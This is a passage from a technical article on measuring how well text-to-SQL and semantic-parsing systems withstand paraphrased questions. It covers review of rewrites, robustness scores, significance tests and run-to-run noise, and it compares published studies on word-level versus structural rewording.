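| ORDER BY, LIMIT | It loses the order, or asks for several items instead of one |
| Table and column names | A new word fits another column at least as well |
| The whole query | A careful reader could defend a different query |

The rewrite about the "distribution of countries" fails the check in the first row. The row on table and column names matters most for rewrites that replace key words, while the rows on output and conditions matter most for those that restructure the sentence.

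Two people should review each rewrite separately. If they disagree, the one who wants to reject it has to write an alternative query that fits the rewrite and isn't equivalent to the gold query. The disputed rewrite is removed from the main test only if a third reviewer decides that a careful reader could defend that alternative query.

Zhou and colleagues treat "How many singers are from each country?" as an equivalent rewrite of "Show all countries and the number of singers in each country". A strict reviewer might read the rewrite as a request for the counts alone and propose a query that leaves out the countries' names. The third reviewer should still keep the rewrite, because counts without the countries' names would be useless to the person asking.

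This rule is stricter than a majority vote because one reviewer with a good alternative query can overrule two who missed it. Strictness is the better choice, since a bad rewrite that stays in the test counts as a false failure for every good system. But reviewers may also reject unusual wording that real users would type, so the tester should try to repair a rejected rewrite before dropping it. If that fails, the tester should also drop the original question and all its other rewrites from the comparison, so that the word-level and structural scores still cover the same questions.

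Testers should report the number of rejected rewrites separately for each kind of rewrite. If there are too many to review, they can check a random sample of each kind. To support a claim that fewer than 2% of rewrites changed the meaning, a reviewer would have to read about 150 and find no changes in meaning. Reviewing only the rewrites that a system got wrong makes the system look better than it is, because it removes rewrites with changed meanings from the failures but leaves them among the successes.

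## Scoring the test and separating brittleness from noise

Once the rewrites have passed review, the tester runs the system on every original and every rewrite and marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose that 200 original questions each have one word-level rewrite, with these results:

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| Original wrong | 11 | 49 | 60 |
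| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Accuracy is 140/200 = 70% before rewriting and 130/200 = 65% after, so the accuracy drop is 5 percentage points. Robustness accuracy is the share of originally correct answers that remain correct after rewriting, 119/140 = 85%.

Chang and colleagues call these scores pre-perturbation, post-perturbation and relative robustness accuracy, while Huang and colleagues call them standard, perturbation and robust accuracy.

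### What each score hides

Low accuracy on the rewritten questions can come from brittleness or from questions that the system could never answer. Measuring the drop from the original accuracy separates the two, but gains cancel losses in the difference. In the example, 32 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the drop reflects only the net loss of ten.

The drop in accuracy also makes weak systems look robust, because their accuracy has less room to fall. Chang and colleagues include 119 rewrites that imply a column through a comparison, such as "most gas efficient". On these, a version of the T5-3B language model fell only from 49.6% to 48.7%, while the SMBOP system fell 17.6 points, from 75.6% to 58.0%, but was still more accurate.

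Robustness accuracy ignores the 11 gains, so it can only show harm. It is also calculated from fewer questions when the system is weak. If a system gets only 20 of the 200 originals right, one lost answer lowers its score by five percentage points.

A published "drop" in accuracy may be relative to the starting accuracy. In their abstract, Chang and colleagues report a 14.0% drop for PICARD, the most robust system they tested. Its average accuracy fell 10.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to 65.9%, and 10.7 is 14.0% of 76.6.

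The averaging method can matter even more. One parser that Huang and colleagues tested lost 12.9 points on GeoQuery when every rewrite counted equally, but 22.2 points when each of the six rewriting methods counted equally.

If each question has several rewrites, the tester can also use a stricter score, which gives credit for a question only when the system answers all of its rewrites correctly:

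strict accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ Πⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the system answers rewrite j of question i correctly and 0 if it does not. This score suits an interface whose users phrase the same request in many ways and all need the same answer. But it depends on the number of rewrites. A system that gets each rewrite right 95% of the time, independently, scores 86% with three rewrites per question and 60% with ten. Bad rewrites also affect this score more, because a single one can make the whole question count as wrong. If 3% of rewrites changed the meaning, about 14% of questions with five rewrites would have at least one bad one.

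### Whether the drop could be chance

Only the 32 questions with a changed result help to decide whether the 5-point drop is real. If rewording made no difference, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 32 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 11:

p = 2 · Σₖ₌₀¹¹ C(32, k) / 2³² ≈ 0.11

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in nine, so this sample doesn't establish a drop. An approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of half a point to a loss of 10.5 points, so the sample doesn't rule out a drop either.

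The same two accuracies can be stronger evidence of a real drop. With 12 losses and 2 gains, accuracy would still fall from 70% to 65%, but p would be about 0.013. If the test had twice as many questions and the original pattern held, with 42 losses and 22 gains, p would be about 0.02. A reader who sees only "70% to 65%" can't tell these cases apart, so a tester should publish all four counts.

The test assumes one pair per question. Five rewrites of the same question share a database and a gold query, and a system that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. With several rewrites per question, the tester can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's rewrites together, and records how much the drop varies.

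### Comparing word-level and structural rewrites

Now suppose that the same 200 questions also have structural rewrites.

| Version | Right | Accuracy | Lost | Gained | p against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 70% | | | |
| Word-level | 130 | 65% | 21 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Structural | 122 | 61% | 26 | 8 | 0.003 |

Neither p-value compares the two kinds of rewrite with each other, so together they don't show that the system has trouble with structure but not with synonyms. A direct comparison uses the questions on which the system got exactly one of the two rewrites right. Suppose it got only the word-level rewrite right on 22 questions and only the structural one right on 14. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference between the two kinds could easily be chance. At this rate of disagreement, a tester would need roughly 900 questions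 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four percentage points.

Both kinds of rewrite need the same base questions, because a parser's accuracy can differ between question sets even before any rewording. One parser tested by Huang and colleagues scored 86.4% on the GeoQuery originals for the set with a content word replaced and 93.6% on the originals for the reordered set. In the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, PICARD's accuracy on the original questions ranged from 58.8% to 86.9% across the nine paraphrase categories.

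### Running the unchanged question again

A language model can give different answers to exactly the same question. Setting its temperature to 0, so that it always takes the most likely next word, reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests varied over 20 identical runs even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed.

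Measured rates of disagreement between runs differ widely for database questions. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compares two runs of a text-to-SQL agent at temperature 0 that were identical except for a small fix to a validator. Their results differed on 94 of 401 tasks (23.4%). The overall scores were still close, at 60.3% and 57.9%, because 52 of those tasks were correct only in the higher-scoring run and 42 only in the other.

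Some systems are much steadier. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) ran each natural-language search five times. Most searches gave the same result every time, while about 5% varied between completely right and completely wrong.

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that when researchers sent the same BIRD prompts again, the SQL changed for 3.5% to 38.9% of the questions compared, depending on the model and how they ran it. Many of those changes probably didn't affect the answer, and the paper treats accuracy differences below about one point as noise.

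Run-to-run changes can also lean in one direction, as they did for one of its models. Between two runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the same prompts, 34 answers improved and 5 got worse. Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven, so something about the running conditions may have differed. A tester can guard against this by mixing originals and rewrites in the same session.

Run-to-run variation alone can make a system look brittle. Suppose a system always answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly, always fails on 20, and gets the other 80 right half the time, so its accuracy is 70%. If the tester asks the same 200 questions again, the system will miss about 20 of the 140 it got right the first time and correctly answer about 20 that it missed. Its robustness accuracy will be about 120/140 = 86%, close to the 85% in the worked example, even though nobody has reworded anything. The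 system changes between right and wrong on about 20% of questions, less than the 23.4% measured on the 401 tasks.

The tester should therefore run each original as often as its rewrites. With five runs of each version, the accuracy drop is the difference between the average scores. To get a baseline for robustness accuracy, the tester uses a second run of the original in place of the rewrite. If the baseline is 86%, a score of 85% on rewrites is no evidence of brittleness.

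The strict score also needs a baseline from repeated runs, because five rewrites give the system five chances to fail. A fair baseline is the share of original questions that the system answers correctly five times in a row.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined the right and wrong answers from many runs of the same text-to-SQL questions and found that successive runs were almost independent. The usual statistics for averages should therefore work for repeated runs. More runs can't replace more questions, but they are easy to add, whereas each new rewrite needs two human reviewers.

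### Rewrites chosen because they fool a model

Huang and colleagues distinguish meaning-preserving rewrites in general from adversarial examples, which are the rewrites that a particular parser gets wrong. A parser's accuracy on its own adversarial examples is therefore always 0%, whether it fails on half of all rewrites or one in a thousand, so this score doesn't measure how often a user would run into a failure.

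Milder forms of selection cause the same problem. Suppose a system answers 95% of rewrites correctly. The tester writes ten for each question and, where possible, keeps one that the system gets wrong. If failures are independent, about 40% of questions will have at least one failing rewrite (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the test will show a failure rate of about 40% for a system that fails on 5% of rewrites. Some of those failures may also disappear when the tester reruns the same rewrites, because chance helped to select them.

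Choosing rewrites that fool one model can also distort comparisons between systems, since those rewrites will tend to be harder for that model than for others. If the tester chooses synonyms for their effect on a model but writes the structural changes without looking at its answers, the synonyms will seem more harmful by comparison. RobuT's annotators could see a model's predictions as they wrote, so RobuT is better evidence about difficult wordings than about everyday ones.

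An estimate of how often an interface fails in everyday use should also mix the kinds of rewording in the proportions real users would produce. Adversarial rewrites are still useful for finding faults to repair, as long as their scores are kept out of that estimate.

### Wrong gold queries

Faulty marking can cause false drops, as can rewrites that change a question's meaning. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which an AI agent flagged suspicious examples and human experts decided which were wrong. The experts found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. These errors include ambiguous questions, not only incorrect gold queries. The audit did not cover the original Spider dataset.

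Jin and colleagues also corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first, while another system's score fell from 56% to 52%. The systems moved five places on average, although with only 100 questions some of that movement may be due to chance.

An error in the gold query affects the scoring of both the original question and the rewrite, but the effects don't always cancel. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, while its gold query uses a column that includes kindergarten. If a rewording prompted the system to exclude kindergarten, the scoring would count the better answer as a loss in accuracy.

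When a language model writes the rewrite from a faulty gold query, the error can have the opposite effect. The rewrite describes what the faulty query does, so a system that was wrongly marked incorrect on the original question may be marked correct on the rewrite, and this gain would look like robustness.

### Column order and accidental matches

"Show teachers' names and ages" and "Show the ages and names of teachers" ask for the same data. A system that follows the word order will return the columns in a different order for each, and a scoring program that compares rows value by value will mark one of them wrong. Replacing words with synonyms rarely changes the column order, so these errors would mostly lower the score for restructured questions. The tester can keep the requested columns in their original order when restructuring a question, or use a scoring program that accepts either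 order.

Some Spider 2.0-Snow answers fail because of even smaller differences. Jin and colleagues found seven questions where a system had to remove quotation marks from its output to pass, although the questions didn't ask for this.

Wrong queries that return the right result by luck also inflate published scores. *SynSQL* (2026) generated a second set of data for each database and required a correct result on both. Accuracy on BIRD was 6–9% below the official figure. Jin and colleagues give an example in which lap times are stored as text, so sorting them alphabetically can put them in the wrong order. The existing data didn't expose this mistake, so they added a lap of just over 11 minutes. They made similar additions for six of their 100 questions.

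A wrong query can return the right result by chance. In a paired test, this hides a loss if it happens on the rewritten question. If it happens on the original, it can create a false loss, because the system seems to fail only after the rewording when it was wrong both times. Scoring on several databases, as test-suite accuracy does, reduces both errors.

### Questions seen in training

If a model saw the test questions and their queries during training, it may remember some of the queries. Rewording a question can make its query harder to recall, which lowers accuracy. People asking about a private database would not have benefited from remembered queries in the first place, so the drop on a public test set may overstate how much accuracy they would lose by rewording their questions.

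*SPENCE* looks for signs of this by ranking ten rewrites of each question from most to least similar in structure to the original and tracking accuracy across the ranks. It summarizes the trend with Kendall's τ, which is −1 if accuracy falls at every step, 1 if it rises at every step, and near 0 if there is no steady trend.

| Test set | Released | Average τ over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
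| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

Accuracy fell more steadily on older test sets. The most distant rewrites lowered every model's accuracy by more than 10 points on Spider but hardly changed it on BIRD. *SPENCE* interprets this as a sign that models had seen more of the older questions, but notes that the evidence is only correlational.

There are reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. Kendall's τ measures how steady a trend is, not how large, so a drop of only a tenth of a point at each rank would also give −1. *SPENCE* defines contamination as unusual stability on close rewrites followed by a sharp fall on distant ones. The SParC results fit that description, but accuracy on Spider fell noticeably even on the closest rewrites.

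Faulty gold queries could also explain the BIRD result, because rewrites made from them can produce gains that hide losses. Most models did score slightly higher on the closest BIRD rewrites than on the originals. Reviewers could test this by repeating the comparison on a corrected set of BIRD questions.

A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing new questions about a private database and keeping them unpublished. A model can't have memorized the answers, although it may still be more familiar with some phrasings than others.

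### A different query can give the same answer

Comparing the queries generated before and after rewording doesn't require a gold query, but it measures whether the query changes, not whether it is correct. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, paraphrases changed GPT-5-mini's most common query structure for 180 of 200 questions, but Gemini 3 Pro's for only 39. Both counts ignore superficial differences such as spacing and table aliases.

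These figures are not error rates, because queries with different structures can return the same answer. `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` give the same number as long as every singer has an ID. A query that sorts cars by horsepower and takes the first row finds the same car as one that looks for the minimum value, unless several cars tie for the lowest. Even without any rewording, GPT-5-mini often used more than one correct structure. On 35.1% of Spider's development questions, at least eight of its ten queries were correct, and the correct ones had two or more structures.

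The figure of 180 also lacks a baseline of repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues generated only one batch of ten queries for each wording, so some of the changes might also have appeared in a second batch for the original question. Merely listing the tables or columns in a different order changed GPT-5-mini's most common structure for 128 of the 200 questions. The count also includes every question where at least one paraphrase changed the structure, while on average 62% of paraphrases did.

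A small difference in the SQL can change the answer. *SPENCE* prints a failed query for the monthly average number of schools opened in 1980 and attributes the failure to its use of `LIKE` to find the year. `LIKE` should work if the dates begin with the year. A more likely cause is that the system divided by 12 where the gold query divides by 12.0, because SQLite discards the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. Running the queries would show which difference affected the answer.

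### Stable answers from a system that ignores grammar

Stable answers don't prove that a system understands the questions. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) tested an interface for questions about an image classifier's decisions, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. The paper compared a language model trained for the task with a simple program that matches fixed text patterns and fills in a corresponding query.

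| Measure | Language model | Pattern matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 unaltered questions | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after grammar changes | 67.9% | 84.3% |
| Robustness score, grammar changes | 76% | 104% |
| Robustness score, synonyms | 100% | 89% |
| Paraphrases giving the same result as the original | 94.1% | 95.0% |

The pattern matcher is the more robust system by the grammar and consistency scores, although it answers about a quarter of ordinary questions incorrectly. It ignores most of the sentence, so changes to the grammar rarely affect it, a stability that Vasu and Mangannavar call "deafness to syntax". Synonyms do affect it, because they replace the words it looks for.

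The score of 104% also shows why the questions need to be paired. Robustness accuracy as defined here can't exceed 100%, since it counts only correct answers that stay correct after the question is altered. Vasu and Mangannavar instead divide accuracy on altered questions by accuracy on unaltered ones. Only 140 questions had changed grammar, and those were probably easier for the pattern matcher than the full set. The language model's 100% on synonyms should also be read with some caution, because its training questions already included alternatives for words such as "percentage".

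Consistency scores also don't measure whether answers are right, so they are only useful alongside accuracy. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a question that a system gets wrong on every run counts as 100% consistent.

A tester who finds almost no loss on structural rewrites should check whether the system uses word order at all, by trying questions that contain the same words but ask for different things. If "flights from York to Leeds" and "flights from Leeds to York" produce the same query, the system probably did well on the rewrites because it ignores sentence structure.

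## What tests of the two kinds have found

Four studies have tested the same systems on both kinds of rewrite, and their findings differ on which kind lowers accuracy more. The table gives one or two results from each study, as accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Source | System and questions | Words replaced | Sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Coarse2Fine on ATIS | 16.6 | 34.9 |
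| Zhuo and colleagues | Codex on GeoQuery | 14.8 | 25.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | TAPAS on WikiTableQuestions | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | TAPAS on WikiSQL | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| Chang and colleagues | PICARD on Spider | 13.8 | 1.3 |

These studies date from 2021 to 2023 and their systems are obsolete, so the sizes of the losses are only of historical interest. The disagreement is still worth explaining because a tester could easily reproduce it today by choosing the rewrites differently.

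### Parsers trained on a single subject

Huang and colleagues trained three parsers separately on each of three sets of questions: Jobs (job listings, 500 training questions), GeoQuery (600) and ATIS (flight bookings, 4,434). None of the parsers used a large pretrained language model. An answer counted as correct only if its logical form matched the gold one exactly. Coarse2Fine was the most accurate of the three on the original GeoQuery and ATIS questions. These are its accuracies before and after the questions were rewritten.

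| Questions | Content word replaced | Back-translation | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 79.1% to 76.9% | 84.4% to 46.1% | 84.9% to 48.8% |
| GeoQuery | 87.4% to 70.9% | 86.9% to 56.3% | 90.8% to 48.9% |
| ATIS | 85.6% to 68.9% | 86.6% to 63.3% | 87.0% to 52.1% |

All three parsers lost more from reordering than from a replaced content word on all three sets. The gap was widest on Jobs, where replacing content words had little effect. TranX gained 0.4 points there from replaced content words but lost 23 from reordering. The Jobs set is small (its percentages fit a total of 86 reordered questions), but a gap that size is far too large to be chance.

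This looks like strong evidence that the parsers had trouble with sentence structure, but they also had trouble with changes that barely affect it. Coarse2Fine lost 17.8 points on ATIS when a program replaced only function words, slightly more than it lost from new content words. On Jobs, it lost 12.6 points from new function words and 2.1 from new content words. All three parsers failed when "is" became "are" in "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density", although the change adds no information.

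Huang and colleagues interpret errors like this as overfitting, meaning that the parsers had learned to depend on incidental words in their training questions. A parser that has memorized typical phrasings will fail on almost any unusual sentence, and a reordered sentence is more unusual than one with a single new word. The large loss on reordering may therefore have little to do with grammar.

Some of the loss from changing function words may also have occurred because the rewrites changed the meaning of the questions. Nobody checked those rewrites for meaning, on the grounds that function words rarely affect it. But replacing "from" with "to" in a question about flights changes which trip the user is asking about.

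The parsers' failures overlapped more on ATIS than on Jobs. On ATIS, more than half of the rewrites that made at least one parser fail made all three fail. On Jobs, less than a quarter did, so most failures there depended on the particular parser. Word-level changes made up nearly 70% of the shared failures on ATIS, partly because they are easy to produce in large numbers. A kind of rewrite can therefore have a lower failure rate and still account for most of the failures in a test.

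Two of the published robustness accuracies for back-translation on ATIS, 79.9% for Coarse2Fine and 76.6% for TranX, can't be right and shouldn't be reused. Both are identical to the figures for replaced content words. For Coarse2Fine, 79.9% of its original accuracy of 86.6% would be about 69%, but its accuracy after back-translation was only 63.3%.

### Codex on the same kind of questions

Codex, a 175-billion-parameter language model trained on code, had far more pretraining than those parsers. Zhuo and colleagues gave it the database schema and asked it for SQL, first with no worked examples and later with up to 50, and scored its answers by execution accuracy. For each rewrite, a program produced 20 candidates and kept the ten most similar to the original, and human experts picked the best of those.

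| GeoQuery questions | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| Two words replaced with synonyms | 42.3% | 67.0% |
| Two words swapped | 37.4% | 63.1% |
| An irrelevant phrase added | 35.7% | 59.9% |
| Whole question reworded | 31.9% | 57.3% |

Full rewording lowered scores by about ten points more than synonyms did, and the gap stayed about the same when Codex had 50 examples to learn from. The pattern was similar on Scholar, a set of questions about academic papers. With ten examples, Codex's score there fell 14.3 points with synonyms and 22.2 with full rewording.

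The rows in the middle make this harder to interpret. Swapping two words changes only their order, so it comes closest to testing structure alone. It lowered performance by five points more than substituting synonyms did, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 182 questions, where five points would be nine questions. A swap also usually produces a sentence that nobody would write. Adding a phrase such as "who is who" lowered performance more than the swap did, although it leaves the original sentence intact. Codex seems to have been sensitive to odd input in general.

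The synonyms were also a weak test of schema linking, because the program replaced two random words, whether or not they referred to anything in the database. In the paper's example, "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" became "what will you tell me about a population of missouri", which keeps both words that refer to the database, "population" and "missouri".

### Questions about tables

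Results on RobuT, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, suggest the opposite. The table shows accuracy drops in points. WikiTableQuestions requires fairly complex reasoning, while most WikiSQL questions require only filtering a table and perhaps counting or totaling the result.

| System | WikiTable-Questions, word-level | WikiTable-Questions, sentence-level | WikiSQL, word-level | WikiSQL, sentence-level |
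|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 7.0 | 4.5 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| TableFormer | 6.8 | 5.6 | 25.1 | 12.3 |
| TAPEX | 5.5 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 12.9 |
| OmniTab | 3.9 | 2.8 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Word-level changes did more harm in every row, but the evidence on WikiTableQuestions is weak. There were about 2,350 questions of each kind. In a rough calculation that treats the two sets as independent, TAPAS's 2.5-point gap is probably more than chance, but the gaps for TableFormer, TAPEX and OmniTab could easily be noise. GPT-3 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its gap amounts to a difference of about one question. On SQA, a set of linked follow-up questions, TAPAS lost slightly more on word-level changes (5.9 points against 5.3), and TAPEX lost slightly more on sentence-level changes (6.1 against 5.4).

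For TableFormer on WikiTableQuestions, the answer even depends on the score. Its accuracy dropped more on word-level changes, but its robustness accuracy was lower on sentence-level ones, at 77.1% against 78.5%. The published figures make it possible to work out why:

| Per 100 questions | Lost | Gained | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 10.6 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Sentence-level | 11.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

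Sentence-level changes turned slightly more correct answers wrong than word-level changes did, but they also corrected more wrong answers. Robustness accuracy doesn't count those corrections, so it reverses the order and makes sentence-level changes look more harmful. The differences are so small that it is safest to call the result a tie.

On WikiSQL, by contrast, the gaps are around ten points for the four systems trained on its questions, with thousands of questions of each kind. This is probably because those systems relied heavily on matching column names. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the column names with synonyms and left the questions unchanged, the same four systems lost between 11.6 and 19.0 points on WikiSQL, compared with 4.5 to 6.2 on WikiTableQuestions. Renaming columns and replacing words in the questions both did the most damage on WikiSQL, and a mismatch between the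 words of the question and the table would cause both effects.

RobuT's labels do not cleanly separate changes in wording from changes in structure, however. Zhao and colleagues grouped their annotators' paraphrases into types. One word-level type replaces "how many", the phrase that calls for counting. Another changes "who had more points" to "who performed better", which removes the name of the points column. One sentence-level example changes "stock codes" to "ticker symbols", an ordinary synonym for a column name.

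In another sentence-level example, restructuring changed what the question could mean. "When was the first game that Kansas State won by double digits?" became a request for the date when the team "won the first game by double digits". The new wording could refer to the team's opening game instead of its earliest double-digit win.

### Spider questions sorted by what changed

Chang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they sorted paraphrases by the words that changed. PICARD is T5-3B, a pretrained model with three billion parameters, plus a search of the question for values stored in the database and a filter that blocks invalid SQL. The last column shows T5-3B without either addition.

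| What the paraphrase changes | PICARD | PICARD's drop | RATSQL's drop | T5-3B's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a column | 71.0% to 57.2% | 13.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Column implied by a question phrase | 86.9% to 64.9% | 22.0 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Column implied by a value | 82.9% to 69.4% | 13.5 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| Column implied by a comparison | 58.8% to 56.3% | 2.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Synonym for a stored value | 72.5% to 53.0% | 19.5 | 43.7 | 28.2 |
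| Synonym for an operation | 72.6% to 66.3% | 6.3 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Operation implied by a phrase | 85.0% to 82.7% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Several of these | 74.4% to 57.1% | 17.3 | 30.5 | 20.8 |
| None of these | 79.6% to 78.3% | 1.3 | 7.3 | 5.4 |

The last row is the control group, in which only the general phrasing changed. PICARD lost almost no accuracy on it, and all seven systems that Chang and colleagues tested lost at least twice as much on column synonyms as on the control group. The control group has 2,819 paraphrases, so sampling error doesn't explain this result. But some of the paraphrases only add a few words at the beginning, so the row probably underestimates how much a thorough restructuring would lower accuracy.

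Replacing column names in the database with synonyms had a similar effect to replacing words in the question. PICARD fell 16.5 points and RATSQL 20.3. As on WikiSQL, performance depended on whether the question and the column name matched, regardless of which one had changed.

It is less clear whether leaving a column name out is harder than replacing it. PICARD's accuracy fell 8.2 points more when a phrase in the question implied the column than when a synonym replaced its name, but the original questions in the implied-column group were also easier. PICARD lost about 25% of its starting accuracy on implied columns and 19% on synonyms, while T5-3B lost 22% and 26%. The two groups contain different questions, so neither result is much evidence of which change is harder.

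Part of the large drop on value synonyms has a separate cause. A system can choose the correct column and still write a condition that matches no rows. T5-3B kept 35.8% of its correct answers on these paraphrases, and a version that searched the question for stored values kept 46.1%. When the scoring ignored values, both versions kept about two thirds. Much of the loss therefore came from writing values differently from how the database stored them, and the rest from errors elsewhere in the query.

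### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the studies used different rewrites under similar names. Several other differences probably also affected the size of the losses, but the published data can separate the effects of only some of them.

The studies differed in which words they changed. Zhao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues deliberately changed words that help identify columns, values or operations. Zhuo and colleagues replaced random words. Huang and colleagues replaced content words and then kept the versions closest in meaning to the original, which favors mild changes. Such changes sometimes still affected something important. When "major river" became "main river", for example, all three parsers either dropped the condition that the river be major or never wrote it. But a method that doesn't target key words will often miss them, which makes the word-level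 test easier.

Dr.Spider supports this explanation within a single study. PICARD lost 13.8 points when a synonym replaced a column word and 6.3 when one replaced a word for an operation. Both changes replace words, but the first drop was more than twice as large.

New vocabulary in restructured sentences is the cause that the data separate best. Dr.Spider counts every paraphrase as sentence-level. PICARD's drop is 13.6 points across the eight categories that change key words, pooled with each paraphrase counting equally, and 1.3 points in the control group. A tester who reported only the pooled figure would conclude that PICARD handled new sentence structures badly, when most of the loss came with changes to key words.

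The same problem affects the back-translations and the full rewordings that Codex received. One back-translation turned "list job using sql" into "what kind of work do you have with sql", which replaces the word "job" as well as restructuring the sentence. This problem can't explain the results for reordering, though, because Huang and colleagues state that their reordered questions kept the original vocabulary. Those questions caused the largest losses.

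Some of the reordered sentences were very strange, which may also explain the reordering results. All three parsers failed on "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi", which was rewritten from a normal question about the lowest point in the state. The "s0" looks like a placeholder left over from the reordering program.

Crowd workers had already removed 39% of the reordered questions, but some bad ones probably got through. The published figures give an idea of how many it would take to matter. For Coarse2Fine on ATIS, reordering cost 18.3 points more than replacing content words. To remove that gap, accuracy on the faithful reorderings would have to be 87.0 − 16.6 = 70.4%. If the parser got no marks for faulty ones, their share c would have to satisfy

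(1 − c) × 70.4% = 52.1%, so c ≈ 26%.

For poor filtering to explain the whole difference, about a quarter of the accepted reorderings would have to be faulty, even if none of the word replacements were. The same calculation gives 34% for GeoQuery and 41% for Jobs. Poor filtering could explain part of the difference, but probably not all. Nobody compared these reorderings with natural ones, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rest came from unnatural wording.

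Codex had a great deal of pretraining and still lost more accuracy from full rewording than from synonyms. This is evidence against the idea that large-scale pretraining fixed the weakness with sentence structure and left only the weakness with synonyms. Codex was scored by execution accuracy, so the exact matching that Huang and colleagues used can't be the only reason for the pattern.

Within the T5 family, model size made little difference to which kind of rewording was harder. On Spider, the smallest T5 model lost 16.7 points on column synonyms and 6.7 on the control group of general rephrasings. T5-3B, which is more than ten times larger, lost 16.6 and 5.4. The larger model was more accurate overall, so it kept a bigger share of its correct answers.

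GPT-3 had the smallest drops in RobuT, which may be because more pretraining reduces both kinds of loss. Another possible reason is that GPT-3 saw only two worked examples, while the other systems trained on thousands of questions from the same datasets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training taught the other systems shortcuts. Their test can't separate the two explanations.

RobuT's annotators tried to write rewrites that would change the predictions of a small model, TaBERT, which could have made the word-level set harder than the sentence-level one. RobuT has no set of rewrites written without the model, so its data can't show how much this mattered. However, it isn't needed to explain the direction of the result, because Chang and colleagues also found that synonyms for columns hurt performance more than general rephrasing, and they selected paraphrases for accuracy and category,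 not for their effect on any system.

### Evidence from current models

Recent studies have tested much stronger models, but they don't separate the two kinds of rewrite as clearly as Dr.Spider did. *LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4.1. It compared typing noise, such as misspellings and misplaced spaces, with "linguistic variation", which includes back-translation through Chinese, translation into Chinese, and changes of tense and word endings.

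The tests used two settings. In the traditional one, a model picked the relevant tables and columns, then wrote a single query for each of 200 Spider questions. In the agentic one, it worked on 135 questions from the harder Spider 2.0 set and could run queries, read error messages and try again. Each result is an average of five runs, because the answers varied even at temperature 0.

The models coped well with several of the changes, but in the traditional setting, random typos, back-translation and translation into Chinese caused the largest drops. In the agentic setting, odd capital letters and spaces did little harm, while both kinds of translation and wrong word endings caused larger drops. One plausible reason is that an agent can look at the database and recover from a misspelled name, but running more queries doesn't help if it has misunderstood the request. Tu and colleagues acknowledge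 that the two settings used different questions, so the contrast may come from the datasets.

Back-translation is the closest of these changes to an ordinary paraphrase, and it lowered accuracy in both settings. This result is the best evidence here that models from late 2025 and early 2026 were still sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show whether words or structure were responsible, because a translation can change both. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, produced the translations. It was asked to list any nuances lost in translation, but the paper doesn't mention removing the affected questions.

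Some of the other changes alter the meaning or produce unnatural English. The printed example is a question about the year in which the two most common causes of traffic accidents "were" different from those in other years. The future version changes "were" to "will be", which makes the question unanswerable from a database of past accidents. The past version changes "were" to "was", which adds a grammatical error to a question already in the past tense. The version with altered word endings begins "In which year been the two most commoner causes". Errors on these sentences don't necessarily show that a model handles paraphrases badly.

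The samples are also small. If rewording changes the result on a fifth of 135 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy drop extends about 7.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

Tu and colleagues also added unrelated databases to the agent's environment, which lowered accuracy. Databases with similar names lowered it more than random ones did for both models they tested this way. This suggests that models still made errors in deciding which part of the data a question refers to, even when they could explore the database.

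*SPENCE* comes closer to isolating structure because it ranks rewrites by how much their grammar differs from the original's. According to the paper, the nearest rewrites mostly contain synonyms and small changes of order, while the most distant ones move clauses or rebuild the sentence. On Spider, every model lost over ten points on the most distant rewrites. For the two models checked, scores fell with distance at temperatures of both 0 and 1.

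The loss depended partly on which model wrote the rewrites. With Llama 4 Maverick as the writer instead of GPT-5, the drops at the greatest distance were smaller:

| Model answering | Original questions | Most distant rewrites | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
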